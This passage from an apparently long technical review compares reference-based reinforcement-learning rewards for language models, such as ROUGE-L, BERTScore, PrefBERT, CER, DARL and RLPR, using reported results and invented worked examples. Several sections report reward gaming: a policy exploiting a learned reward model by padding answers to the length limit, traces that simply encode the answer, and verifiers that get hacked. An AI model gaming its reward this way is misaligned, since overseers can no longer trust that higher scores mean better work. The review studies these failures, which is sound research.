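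They then trained two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and on two collections of general instructions. The figures are the percentages of answers rated at least 4 out of 5.

| Training | 1.5B model, GPT-4's ratings | 3B model, GPT-4's ratings | 3B model, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.9 | 53.2 | 37.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.6 | 14.1 | 13.4 |
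| ROUGE-L | 8.8 | 40.7 | 41.7 |
| BERTScore | 6.5 | 47.9 | 41.5 |
| Reward model | 65.7 | 71.6 | 31.7 |
| PrefBERT | 65.4 | 70.7 | 51.0 |

Training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore made both models worse by GPT-4's ratings, much as training on ROUGE-L did in Xu and colleagues' experiments on two open-ended tasks. The human raters, four of the paper's authors, saw a slight improvement in the 3B model. PrefBERT worked better than either metric by both the human and GPT-4 ratings, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Its overall result of 51.0% can't be a correct average, because it is lower than its result on each of the three datasets (60%, 55% and 55%). Its mean rating is only slightly higher than ROUGE-L's, at 3.36 compared with 3.31.

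The poor result for ROUGE-L and BERTScore seems to conflict with BLEU's success in *BLEUBERI*. The references are a likelier explanation than the metrics, because Chang and colleagues also trained with BERTScore and five references and reached 44.2, close to BLEU's 45.3. Supervised fine-tuning on Li and colleagues' data lowered the share of good answers to about 14%, so imitating these references was itself harmful. Many of them are casual Reddit comments or answers from an older OpenAI model, while the starting models had already received instruction training. Chang and colleagues mostly started from base models, which had far more to learn from their references.

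Li and colleagues also found that the average ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training and the BERTScore reward by 0.25. They suggest that the signal was too weak. The trained models tended to give generic answers. When asked to classify AI technologies, for example, the models defined each one without classifying it.

A policy can exploit a learned score, as happened with the reward model. By step 60, the 3B model's answers had reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. In the final evaluation they averaged 710 words, compared with 258 for the model trained with PrefBERT and 194 for the starting model. GPT-4 rated these long answers highest, but the human raters placed them below the starting model's. This is over-optimisation, where training keeps raising a score after higher scores have stopped meaning better answers. PrefBERT may have avoided this failure because the reference gives it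 an example of a reasonable length.

### Adding checks for contradictions and names

Another option is to combine similarity with checks that target its blind spots. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs*, use three scores to train a model that answers questions about images:

S = 0.60 · similarity + 0.28 · consistency + 0.12 · entities

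Similarity is the cosine between sentence embeddings. A second network measures consistency by classifying whether the answer and the reference imply or contradict each other. The entity score measures how well the names and other specific items in the two texts match. The reward is +1 if S exceeds a threshold, which rises from 0.7 to 0.8 early in training, and −1 otherwise.

With these weights, if a contradiction scores 0 for consistency, the false blood pressure answer can score at most 0.72, however close its wording is to the reference. It could pass at the start of training but would fail once the threshold had risen.

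With this reward alone, however, the model barely improved on chest X-rays, and the share of its words that matched the reference reports rose only from 11.6% to 11.8%. The starting model had so little knowledge of X-rays that it rarely wrote a report good enough to pass, and when every output in a group gets −1, the group provides no training signal. A graded similarity score would still have distinguished a poor report from a very poor one, but the threshold gives both −1.

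The large gain came from changing how much of the answer the policy has to write. At first, the program supplies most of the reference answer and the policy only has to finish it. The program then supplies less and less until the policy writes the whole answer. With this schedule and extra weight on hard questions, the word match reached 33.4%, close to the 34.0% from supervised fine-tuning. When Yan and colleagues tested the two additions separately on image captions, the schedule helped more than the weighting.

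The reward-trained model also lost less of its general ability. On MMMU, a set of exam questions with images, supervised fine-tuning on X-ray reports lowered the score from 51.2% to 41.1%, while the full reward-based method ended at 50.1%.

### Treating a report as a set of findings

A radiology report lists findings, such as a normal heart or fluid around a lung, in no fixed order. BLEU and ROUGE-L would penalise a correct report for listing them in a different order from the reference. *SDR* (Gulluk, Van Puyvelde et al., 2026) therefore splits both reports into sentences, embeds each sentence and compares the two sets of embeddings. The distance between two sentences is (1 − *s*)/2, where *s* is the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

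They test two ways of combining these distances. Both start by finding, for each sentence in either report, the distance to the nearest sentence in the other. The Chamfer distance averages these values within each report and then averages the two results. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these values. The reward is 1 minus whichever distance is used.

Suppose a reference report has three findings, the third being fluid around the left lung. One generated report closely matches the first two findings but leaves out the fluid. Another covers all three findings, but in less similar words. The distances in this example are invented.

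| Generated report | Nearest distances, generated sentences | Nearest distances, reference sentences | Chamfer reward | Hausdorff reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the fluid | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Covers all three findings | 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Chamfer ranks the report with the missing finding above the complete one, because two close matches make up for the omission, while Hausdorff does the reverse. Neither helps if the embeddings place "fluid around the left lung" close to "no fluid around the left lung", which is a serious risk in reports that consist largely of things the radiologist did not find.

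Gulluk and colleagues trained three small vision-language models, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO. The table gives the average results on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with reports. RadGraph F1 compares the findings and body parts in two reports, and CheXbert F1 compares the conditions that each report implies.

| Training | BERTScore | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
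| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.316 | 0.202 | 0.495 |
| Then exact-match reward | 0.287 | 0.172 | 0.473 |
| Then Chamfer reward | 0.333 | 0.218 | 0.498 |
| Then Hausdorff reward | 0.336 | 0.219 | 0.515 |

The two clinical metrics are more informative because they depend less on wording, and they improved only modestly. On a second dataset, Chamfer did best on average, but not in every case. It raised the smallest model's BERTScore from 0.339 to 0.367 but lowered its RadGraph F1 from 0.247 to 0.224, so that model's reports became more similar to the references overall while matching fewer of their specific findings. No radiologist assessed the reports.

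Another experiment by Gulluk and colleagues suggests that part of the improvement comes from writing more like a radiologist. They had general-purpose models write several reports for each X-ray and picked the one closest to the training reports, which describe other patients. This selection uses no information about the correct report, yet it raised GPT-4o mini's BERTScore from 0.206 to 0.245 and its CheXbert F1 from 0.695 to 0.716. These gains are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of many selection rules. For a model already trained with the Chamfer reward, selection left BERTScore unchanged at 0.351. Perhaps training had already made its reports typical, or its samples were too similar for selection to matter.

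### Raising one metric at the expense of others

A higher score is hard to interpret when the same text metric is used for both the reward and the evaluation. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues, 2025) shows this by training one model with several metrics in turn. The model, IBM's two-billion-parameter Granite Speech, takes in a recording and answers a question about it in text. METEOR in the table is another translation metric, which also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches.

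| Training | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.7 | 51.3 | 53.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.9 | 61.5 | 64.6 |
| BLEU reward | 44.9 | 64.9 | 68.5 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 38.0 | 65.4 | 59.3 |
| METEOR reward | 37.7 | 62.6 | 70.3 |

Training on each metric gave the best score on that metric. Training on ROUGE-L instead of BLEU raised ROUGE-L by half a point but lowered BLEU by 7 points and METEOR by 9, leaving both below the scores from supervised fine-tuning. All the trained models beat the starting model on every metric, so the rewards encourage some of the same improvements but differ in what else they encourage.

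Answer length may explain some of that difference. METEOR gives more weight to covering the reference than to avoiding extra words, so training on it could favour longer answers, which would lower the share of their word sequences that match the reference, and so their BLEU score. A policy trained on ROUGE-L might leave out uncertain words and trigger BLEU's penalty for short answers. Elmakies and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so this is a guess.

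They recommend BLEU because it gave the highest average score across six metrics. But all six measure similarity to the same reference, and three are versions of ROUGE, so the average can't show which model gives the best answers.

Elmakies and colleagues also tried including the reference as one of the eight outputs in each rollout group. Its BLEU score is always 1, so it gets a high advantage and the policy learns to produce it, much as it would from a reference-answer term. This improved translation from English speech to German text but worsened question answering. The model had previously been trained on translation but not on spoken question answering, and the researchers suspect that the reference answers were too far from what it could already produce.

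### Better answers without better reasoning

Similarity rewards mostly improve how well a model follows the prompt and presents its answer. Li and colleagues examined 26 cases in which raters preferred the PrefBERT-trained model to its starting model. In these cases, the trained model was better at following explicit instructions, such as a two-sentence limit, and had better tone and fluency. The trained model also used formatting such as headings and lists in 81% of its answers, up from 29%.

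To test whether reasoning helps, Chang and colleagues had the 7B model write a reasoning trace before each answer and computed BLEU on the answer only. Its benchmark average after training fell from 45.3 to 38.6, and its score on the hardest benchmark fell from 13.3 to 2.7. They had to halve the batch size to fit the longer outputs into memory, which may account for some of the drop. Most of the training prompts were writing tasks, where a trace helps less than in mathematics.

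Yan and colleagues also left out the reasoning trace, and they attribute part of their reward's advantage over standard GRPO to that choice. On image captions, the version without reasoning matched 44.4% of words, compared with 22.5% for standard GRPO and 44.6% for the untrained model. Gulluk and colleagues' models write the report's findings section between tags that normally mark reasoning, and the reward compares that section with the reference like the rest of the answer.

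## What happens when several different answers are right?

The policy's answer can be correct and still differ from the reference. It may be a paraphrase or an equally good alternative, or the reference itself may be wrong or incomplete. Newer methods help mainly with paraphrases.

### Paraphrases, alternatives and faulty references

In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, Xiao, Xu and Cao give the example of the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?" with the reference answer "No". The answer "Quantum physics is not deterministic" means the same thing. A likelihood reward ignores the answer the policy wrote, so a sound reasoning trace still earns some reward, but only as much as the probability of the bare word "No" after that trace. A word-overlap score would be 0 because the two answers share no words.

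Embedding similarity can work better when several answers are right. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the cosine similarity s of two sentence embeddings, aiming to treat paraphrases as equally valid. The reward is 0 up to a threshold τ and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) above it. With τ = 0.6, a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.9 earns 0.75.

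Suppose the task is "Name a prime number between 20 and 30" and the reference is 23. The answer 29 is just as good, but a trace that settles on 29 makes 23 improbable, so its likelihood reward is close to zero. A trace that settles on 27, which isn't prime, gets about the same reward. Similarity to "23" can't distinguish 29 from 27 either. In creative writing, almost every good answer is, like 29, a valid alternative to the reference. Yang and colleagues correctly point out that a perplexity reward, as defined, measures support for one continuation of a story without assuming that it is the only valid one, but a plan for a different and equally good chapter still tends to earn less.

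With a faulty reference, a worse answer can get a higher reward than a better one. If the task is to solve x² = 9 and the reference is only "3", the model will probably assign the reference a higher likelihood after a trace that omits the negative root than after a complete trace. A similarity reward also scores the incomplete answer higher.

One question can combine these problems. *DARL* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a training question that asks for the wavelength of a photon with an energy of 8 electronvolts. The reference answer is 154.55 nm. One trained model answered 155 nm and another answered 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ m, which is the same length. The true value is 154.98 nm, so both models were closer than the reference. Whether their answers count as equivalent to the reference depends on how many digits the grader wants. *AutoVerifier* (2026) makes the related point that equivalence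 can depend on unstated assumptions about the question and the scoring.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give some idea of how common these cases are in mathematics. They re-examined answers by a Qwen model that an earlier dataset had labelled as wrong, and removed 16.4% of them as correct or possibly correct. In 9.0% of the dataset, the reference gave only some of the correct answers. The other removed answers were correct but in a form that the checking program had failed to recognise.

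### Conditional Expectation Reward

Conditional Expectation Reward (CER), which Xiao and colleagues published in March 2026, keeps the policy's answer y. Its value depends on how probable the reference y⋆ is after the traces that tend to lead to y:

ρ(y, y⋆) = E_z′ [ π(y⋆ | x, z′) ], with z′ drawn from π(z′ | x, y)

The idea is that two answers with the same meaning should tend to follow from the same reasoning. The policy can't easily sample traces backwards from an answer, but Bayes' rule makes this unnecessary. The program samples M traces in the usual way and weights each by the probability it gives to y:

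ρ(y, y⋆) ≈ Σⱼ π(y | x, zⱼ) · π(y⋆ | x, zⱼ) / Σⱼ π(y | x, zⱼ)

The rollout group can supply these traces, so CER needs no extra sampling. The next table applies the formula to the quantum question, using invented probabilities after three traces. The advantages are for a group in which the policy writes each answer once.

| | "No" (reference) | "It is not deterministic" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
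| Probability after trace 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability after trace 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Probability after trace 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Exact-match reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CER | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| RLOO advantage, exact match | +1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| RLOO advantage, CER | +0.19 | +0.06 | −0.25 |

For the paraphrase, the calculation is (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.10) / (0.30 + 0.60 + 0.10) = 0.37. Exact matching would make the paraphrase less probable, while CER makes it slightly more probable.

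Xiao and colleagues prove that the average CER over the policy's answers equals the probability of an exact match. In the example, the policy gives each answer a third of the time overall. The average of the three rewards is also a third, which is the probability of an exact match with "No". CER therefore spreads the credit from exact matching over more answers without adding to the total.

They don't prove that CER reduces to exact matching for each individual answer, but the formula implies it in one limiting case. Suppose each trace fixes the answer's wording, so that trace 1 always leads to "No", trace 2 to the paraphrase and trace 3 to "Yes". The rewards then become 1, 0 and 0, because CER gives a paraphrase credit only if the same trace could also lead to the reference answer, "No".

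The proof also implies that CER and exact matching would have the same gradient if the program differentiated the reward, because their average rewards are equal for any policy parameters. Xiao and colleagues instead treat the reward as a fixed number during each update, citing stability. The difference between how CER and exact matching treat paraphrases depends on this choice.

The same mechanism can give partial credit to wrong answers. One training question asks how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in the digit 3. The correct answer, 14, received a CER of 0.752, while 13 received 0.313 and 94 received 0.00004. Xiao and colleagues attribute the score for 13 to its closeness to 14, but the formula doesn't measure numerical distance. The traces that led to 13 must also have made 14 fairly likely, perhaps because they left the count uncertain. CER measures how interchangeable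 two answers are under the policy, which may split probability between a right answer and a wrong one just as it does between two phrasings of the same answer.

This also limits how much credit CER can give to alternative answers. In the prime-number task, 29 gets substantial credit after a trace that lists both 23 and 29 and leaves the choice open, but almost none if every trace that leads to 29 tests only that number and stops.

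### CER's results

Xiao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models with RLOO and 16 outputs per question. One training set had 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics, and the other had 7,500 mathematics problems. The figures are average accuracies on four mathematics tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

| Reward | 4B, general data | 8B, general data | 4B, mathematics data | 8B, mathematics data |
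|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.8 | 38.9 | 30.8 | 38.9 |
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 44.7 |
| Rule program | 47.6 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| Verifier model | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 50.3 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| CER | 48.7 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 50.8 |
| Average of rule program and CER | 49.0 | 52.5 | 48.2 | 51.4 |

CER's clearest lead is over exact matching, especially after training on mathematics, where it is 6 to 7 points. A rule program that handles different notations does as well as CER there. On general data, CER beats the verifier model by 1.0 and 0.5 points, which is too little to rely on without repeated runs. Both general tests are multiple-choice, so they can't test free phrasing.

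VeriFree's low scores on general data are puzzling. Its reward has the same expected value as exact matching, with less noise, yet it did worse at both sizes. VeriFree has been sensitive to details of the set-up before, so the reward may not explain all of its gap to CER.

Varying M is a cleaner test of the idea. If M = 1, the weights cancel and CER is the probability of the reference after one trace. If that trace is the output's own, this is VeriFree's reward without the reference-answer term. After training on general data, the 4B model averaged 46.4% with M = 1, 47.7% with M = 2, and 48.7% with M = 16, so comparing answers across traces seems to help. It also takes time, because scoring 16 distinct answers and the reference after each of 16 traces requires 272 forward passes per question. Training took 47.0 hours with M = 1, 67.4 hours with M = 16, and 57.5 hours for the verifier model.

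### DARL: a bonus for departing from the reference

A reward tied to one reference could also reduce the variety of the policy's answers. Huang and colleagues argue that existing likelihood rewards do this, and they designed their method, DARL, to prevent it. While training Qwen2.5-7B with RLPR and with DARL, they tracked the policy's entropy (the randomness of its token choices) and the log-probability of paraphrased references. Entropy fell rapidly early in RLPR training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote three paraphrases of each reference, and a manual check of 2,000 paraphrases found no errors.

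DARL builds on RLPR's mean-probability reward. Write r(y⋆) for the average token probability of the reference after a trace and r(y) for that of the policy's own answer. With the default settings, the reward is

0.99 · r(y⋆) + 0.01 · Δ, with Δ = max( r(y⋆) − r(y), 0 )

and the program drops the second part, the bonus, if Δ is larger than r(y⋆)/10. If both answers are probable after the same trace and their scores are close, Huang and colleagues reason, they are likely to be consistent with each other. The permitted distance grows as the policy becomes surer of the reference.

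For example, if r(y⋆) is 0.80, the limit is 0.08. An answer with an average probability of 0.75 gets a bonus of 0.0005, and one with 0.70 gets none because it is more than 0.08 below the reference. An answer with 0.85 also gets none, because Δ is 0. The policy therefore gets no bonus for a paraphrase with a higher average probability than the reference.

The formula doesn't check whether the policy's answer is correct. Suppose the reference is 12 and, after a trace, the policy gives 12 a probability of 0.52 and 15 a probability of 0.48. Only the output that ends in 15 earns a bonus.

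The bonus also can't exceed 0.001, so under GRPO it matters mainly when all the traces in a group make the reference almost equally probable. RLPR's filter is designed to drop such groups.

The evidence on diversity is mixed. DARL kept entropy higher than RLPR in the middle of training, but later RLPR's entropy rose again while DARL's levelled off, so RLPR did not keep narrowing the policy throughout training. DARL gave both the original and the reworded references a higher log-probability than RLPR did. This shows that DARL predicts correct answers better in general, but not necessarily that it spreads probability more evenly across different wordings.

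On six reasoning tests, DARL averaged 51.3% and RLPR 50.0%. Without AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, DARL's average lead falls from 1.3 points to 0.2. With a Llama model, the two methods scored almost the same. The reported gain is larger on seven tests of logic, programming and writing, where DARL averaged 46.5% and RLPR 37.0%, a difference of 9.5 points. The next table shows why most of that gain probably has another cause.

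| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | AutoLogic (logic puzzles) | HumanEval+ (programming) | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPR in the main comparison | 31.9 | 59.1 | 67.5 |
| DARL with the bonus switched off | 42.4 | 67.7 | 67.5 |
| DARL | 43.9 | 73.2 | 70.9 |

Without the bonus, DARL uses the same reward as RLPR, yet that run scored about 10 points higher on logic and 9 points higher on programming than the RLPR model in the main comparison. DARL leads that model by an average of 9.8 points on these three tests, but the bonus accounts for only 3.5 of those points. Even this gain is uncertain, because it amounts to nine of 164 problems on HumanEval+ and disappeared when Huang and colleagues raised the bonus weight from 0.01 to 0.05. Adding the bonus to VeriFree raised its average on the seven tests from 43.6% to 44.8%.

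The improvement on WritingBench is the most relevant to questions with many good answers, though a seven-billion-parameter model graded the responses. Huang and colleagues also didn't test whether the policy finds different ways to solve a problem. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) distinguishes diversity of approach from diversity of wording, and rewritten references capture only diversity of wording.

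Models can also lose variety when trained with ordinary verifiable rewards. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe how a model becomes more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many. They attribute this to further training on problems the model can already solve, which concentrates probability on the solutions it tends to produce. Reinforcement learning does not always reduce variety, however. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the reinforcement-learning stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity on school mathematics in one series of models, but increased diversity on most tasks in another.

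### Storing more than one reference

A more direct remedy is to give each question several references. A likelihood reward can then add up their probabilities. In the quantum example, with "No" as the only reference, the three traces get rewards of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Adding "It is not deterministic" as a second reference raises the rewards to 0.90, 0.90 and 0.20, so the two sound traces tie and the unsound one scores far lower.

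There is little evidence on how much adding reference answers helps. Zhou and colleagues saw only a slight improvement when they added equivalent answers in mathematics, and Chang and colleagues found that five references did no better than one in their BLEU experiments. Huang and colleagues produced rewritten references that could have served as extra references for general questions, but used them only to measure diversity.

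Paraphrases are easy to produce because a language model can rewrite the reference answer without solving the question, but finding a different correct answer requires solving the question again. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro search for every correct answer to each mathematics problem. This is feasible when a problem has only a few correct answers, but a story has too many good continuations to list.

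### When the reference is wrong

None of these methods solves the problem of a faulty reference. CER, DARL and VeriFree all take the reference as the standard, and paraphrasing a wrong reference produces more wrong references. A likelihood reward could make the problem worse. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong references that the policy can produce from those it can't. If no output matches a wrong reference, a 0/1 reward gives every output a 0, and the policy learns nothing from it. A likelihood reward still ranks the traces by how probable they make the wrong reference, and with a log-probability reward the differences between traces matter even when those probabilities are tiny.

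The experiments on faulty references used 0/1 rewards, so this extra risk is untested. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on references that were all wrong, taken from the model's own mistakes. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct references, and about the same as one rewarded only for correct formatting. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than on correct data, because it easily reproduced its own mistakes. It would probably also earn high likelihood rewards on such references. When 10% of the references were wrong, scores across the mathematics tests fell by only 1.5 points.

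*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In most of its settings, replacing up to 30% of the references with the model's most frequent wrong answer left test results close to those with correct data. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science even at 70%, but a Llama model learned the wrong answers in mathematics almost as quickly as the right ones. A small share of wrong references may therefore do limited harm, though the share a model can tolerate varies.

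Wrong references are common in some datasets. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions with database queries as references, and had to correct 372 of them. One researcher proposed each correction and a second verified it. Across five models, training on the uncorrected examples gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. In their mathematics experiments, where half the references were wrong, changing the training algorithm did not help. Gupta and Joshi's review found that rechecking references was the only remedy that worked for wrong ones.

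## Do these rewards measure good reasoning or closeness to the reference?

A likelihood reward rises whenever the reference becomes more probable, and good reasoning is only one possible cause. The policy may also reach the right answer through faulty steps, or use a word or format that appears in the reference. Training can also make the reference more probable after any trace, and a reference-answer term does this directly. Similarity rewards have much the same problem, because an answer can resemble the reference for any of these reasons.

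### How to separate the causes

Suppose the question is what 12 pens cost if 3 pens cost 2 euros, and the reference is "8 euros". A sound trace divides 12 by 3 and multiplies by 2. A faulty trace subtracts 4 from 12 for no good reason and also gets 8. A third trace calculates nothing and only states that the answer should be a number followed by "euros".

The table gives invented mean-probability rewards for these traces under four conditions. The second column of figures uses a trace from a different question about prices. The third replaces the reference with a paraphrase, and the fourth replaces it with a wrong answer in the same style.

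| Trace | "8 euros" | "8 euros", trace from another question | "€8" | "9 euros" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | – | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Sound steps, ending in 8 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Faulty steps, ending in 8 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Remark about format | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

All three traces help compared with no trace, but this comparison doesn't show why. The other conditions show that the remark about format doesn't help by reasoning toward the answer. It helps just as much when it comes from another question, makes the paraphrase less probable, and supports a wrong price almost as strongly as the right one.

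The sound trace and the faulty trace get the same reward in every column because both end in 8. Changing the reference can't give them different rewards, so someone has to check the steps to tell them apart.

Training can make the reference answer more likely regardless of the reasoning trace. If the policy has learned to write "8 euros" whatever comes before, the reward without a trace might rise from 0.30 to 0.65. A rising reward during training is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning unless the researchers also track the probability of the reference without a trace.

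### Which of these checks exist

The most common check is the comparison against no trace. Yu and colleagues build it into RLPR's reward and run none of the other three checks. Native Reasoning Training and VR-CLI also use it. *P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that compares the trace so far with a masked copy of itself.

A large gain over no trace can be a bad sign. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) deals with traces that a model writes for an answer it already has. Let ℓ be the answer's average log-probability per token. The paper measures the share of the model's initial uncertainty that the trace removes:

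A = ( ℓ(answer | question, trace) − ℓ(answer | question) ) / ( −ℓ(answer | question) )

with the result clipped to between 0 and 1. If a trace raises the typical token probability from 0.25 to 0.93, A is about 0.95. The paper treats a disproportionately high value as a sign that the trace simply encodes the answer. RLPR rewards nearly the same quantity.

Whether a high reward reflects good reasoning or closeness to the reference probably depends on the answer's length. A sound calculation that ends in 8 makes "8 euros" almost certain, so a high reward isn't suspicious in that case. But an outline of an essay doesn't determine its exact wording, so a trace that makes every word predictable must contain most of the text.

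*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) also penalises large gains. One model rewrites a question to make it easier for another to solve, and the rewriter loses reward if the new question lowers the answer's perplexity by more than a set proportion. The case for a penalty is clearer here because a rewritten question should help the solver without giving away the answer, whereas a reasoning trace is supposed to arrive at it.

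The contrastive reward that Gurung and colleagues added to VR-CLI is similar to swapping, since it also tests each plan on a chapter from another book. Huang and colleagues tracked the probability of paraphrased references during training, but to measure diversity. Zhu and Kang trained on wrong references, but with a 0/1 reward, so their results don't show whether a likelihood reward would distinguish a right reference from a wrong one in the same style. The false sentence about blood pressure is effectively such a test for word-overlap metrics, and it scored higher than two true sentences.

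A further check would find which part of the trace raises the reward. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), which studies how one model's reasoning helps another, locates the first segment of a trace that states the complete correct answer. For competition problems with integer answers, a program searches for the number. For other questions, a language model looks for a full statement of the answer. One could compute the likelihood reward with the trace cut at each segment. If the reward jumped only where the answer appears, it would mostly measure whether the trace states the reference. If it rose earlier, the intermediate steps would matter too.

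### RLPR's test against human labels

Yu and colleagues tested how well their reward separates correct responses from incorrect ones. They took questions from the general collection by Ma and colleagues and from the mathematics dataset DeepScaleR, and sampled eight responses per question from a publicly released reasoning model. Human annotators labelled each response correct or incorrect. Yu and colleagues then kept 50 random questions from each dataset that had both correct and incorrect responses.

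Their measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For a single question, this is the chance that a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Score | General questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Rule program | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Verifier model by Ma and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Mean probability | at least 0.83 | at least 0.94 |

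The last row follows from the paper's statement that the mean probability improves on the verifier model by at least 20% on general questions and 2% in mathematics. If these are percentage points, the figure for general questions is 0.89. The mean probability also ranked responses better than the product-based reward did on both datasets.

Part of the advantage comes from the continuous score. A rule program gives only 0 or 1, so many pairs of responses tie. If it never accepts a wrong answer, its AUC is 0.5 plus half the share of correct answers it accepts. An AUC of 0.61 would then mean that it accepts 22% of correct answers, the same share as in the much larger test by Ma and colleagues. Most of the rule program's failures on general questions are therefore probably correct answers in an unexpected form, which score 0 just as wrong answers do.

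The gap on general questions is too large to be explained by chance in which questions the researchers sampled. They don't report how much the AUC varies between questions, but if we assume a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 50 questions has a standard error of about 0.03. By the same estimate, the differences in mathematics could easily be due to chance.

But the annotators judged whether responses were correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. A lucky trace with the right answer counts as correct, and a high AUC means that the reward tends to match these labels. The results for small models make it doubtful that the score reflects an assessment of the reasoning. Even when the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model computed the probabilities, the reward ranked responses better than the verifier did on both datasets. A model that small could hardly check university-level arguments,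 but it can copy a result stated in the trace, which makes the reference probable if the two match.

An example from the paper fits this reading. One response puts two options in the wrong order, and the reward drops at the first reference token that differs from the response's order. The low probability there shows where the response disagrees with the reference, not where its reasoning went wrong.

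The test is also limited because its responses came from a model that had not been trained on this reward, so the model had not been optimized to produce traces that score well without being right. Training on the reward can reinforce such traces, and it also changes the probabilities from which RLPR computes the reward. Repeating the test on responses from several points in training would show whether the ranking still holds.

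Yu and colleagues also checked whether the reward depends on a response's length or entropy by computing rank correlations for each question. The correlations averaged −0.060 for length and 0.059 for entropy, and only 8% of questions had a statistically significant correlation. They conclude that the reward is robust to both.

RLPR's test is weak evidence because it can't rule out a length effect large enough to affect training. With eight responses, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test would miss moderate correlations. An average near zero can also result from positive correlations on some questions and negative ones on others. Kwiatkowski and colleagues, with 1,000 traces per question, found an effect of length on proofs. They used a different reward and much longer references, so the two results don't contradict each other.

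### Does "199" deserve more than "1"?

The distance between a numeric answer and the reference is weak evidence of the quality of the reasoning. Yu and colleagues claim that "199" is a better answer than "1" when the reference is "200", but that depends on the question. If it asks how many whole numbers there are from 1 to 200, a policy that answers 199 has subtracted the endpoints and forgotten to add one, so its reasoning was nearly right. If it asks for the smallest multiple of 8 above 195, 199 is not a candidate, because it isn't a multiple of 8. A trace that ends in 1 could also be sound up to the last line, where the policy divided 200 by 200 by mistake.

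The reward doesn't measure that distance anyway. Suppose each digit is a token. The table shows invented probabilities for the digits of "200" after traces that clearly reach different results.

| Result in the trace | "2" | First "0" | Second "0" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 201 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| 290 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

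The results 199 and 1 get the same reward, because neither begins with a 2. The result 290 is off by 90 but gets the same reward as 201, because each matches the reference in two of three digits. For short numbers, the mean probability is rather like a similarity score on the digits.

A trace that ends in 199 could still earn more than one that ends in 1 if it leaves open whether to count an endpoint, since 200 then remains plausible. The extra reward would come from that uncertainty rather than from the number 199. It may be a useful training signal, but Yu and colleagues make a different claim. Their mixed results from combining the two rewards don't settle the matter.

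Giving partial credit for correct steps would make more sense, and Zhong and colleagues try to do this. In one of their examples, two traces both end in a wrong answer, but the first step scores 0.12 in the trace that starts from the wrong dates and 0.87 in the trace that identifies the right items.

### When the answer is right and the reasons are wrong

Measuring how much a reward misses when it scores only answers requires a task where a program can also check the reasons. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built such a task from access rules, which allow or block a software agent's actions. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain, with 124,416 possible combinations. For every decision, a program can list each smallest set of features that determines the outcome regardless of the other features.

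The model explains a decision and cites the features responsible. Its true score combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, how fully it covers one of the smallest sets of features sufficient to settle the decision. Excessive length and a wrong decision lower the score. If three features settle a decision and the model cites those three and five others, its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, which the F1 formula combines into 0.55.

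The researchers then replaced this exact score with rewards that are easier to compute, one of which checks only the decision. Before training, they measured each reward's selection error, which is the chance that the reward ranks the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half. It is the counterpart of the AUC in RLPR's test, so 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

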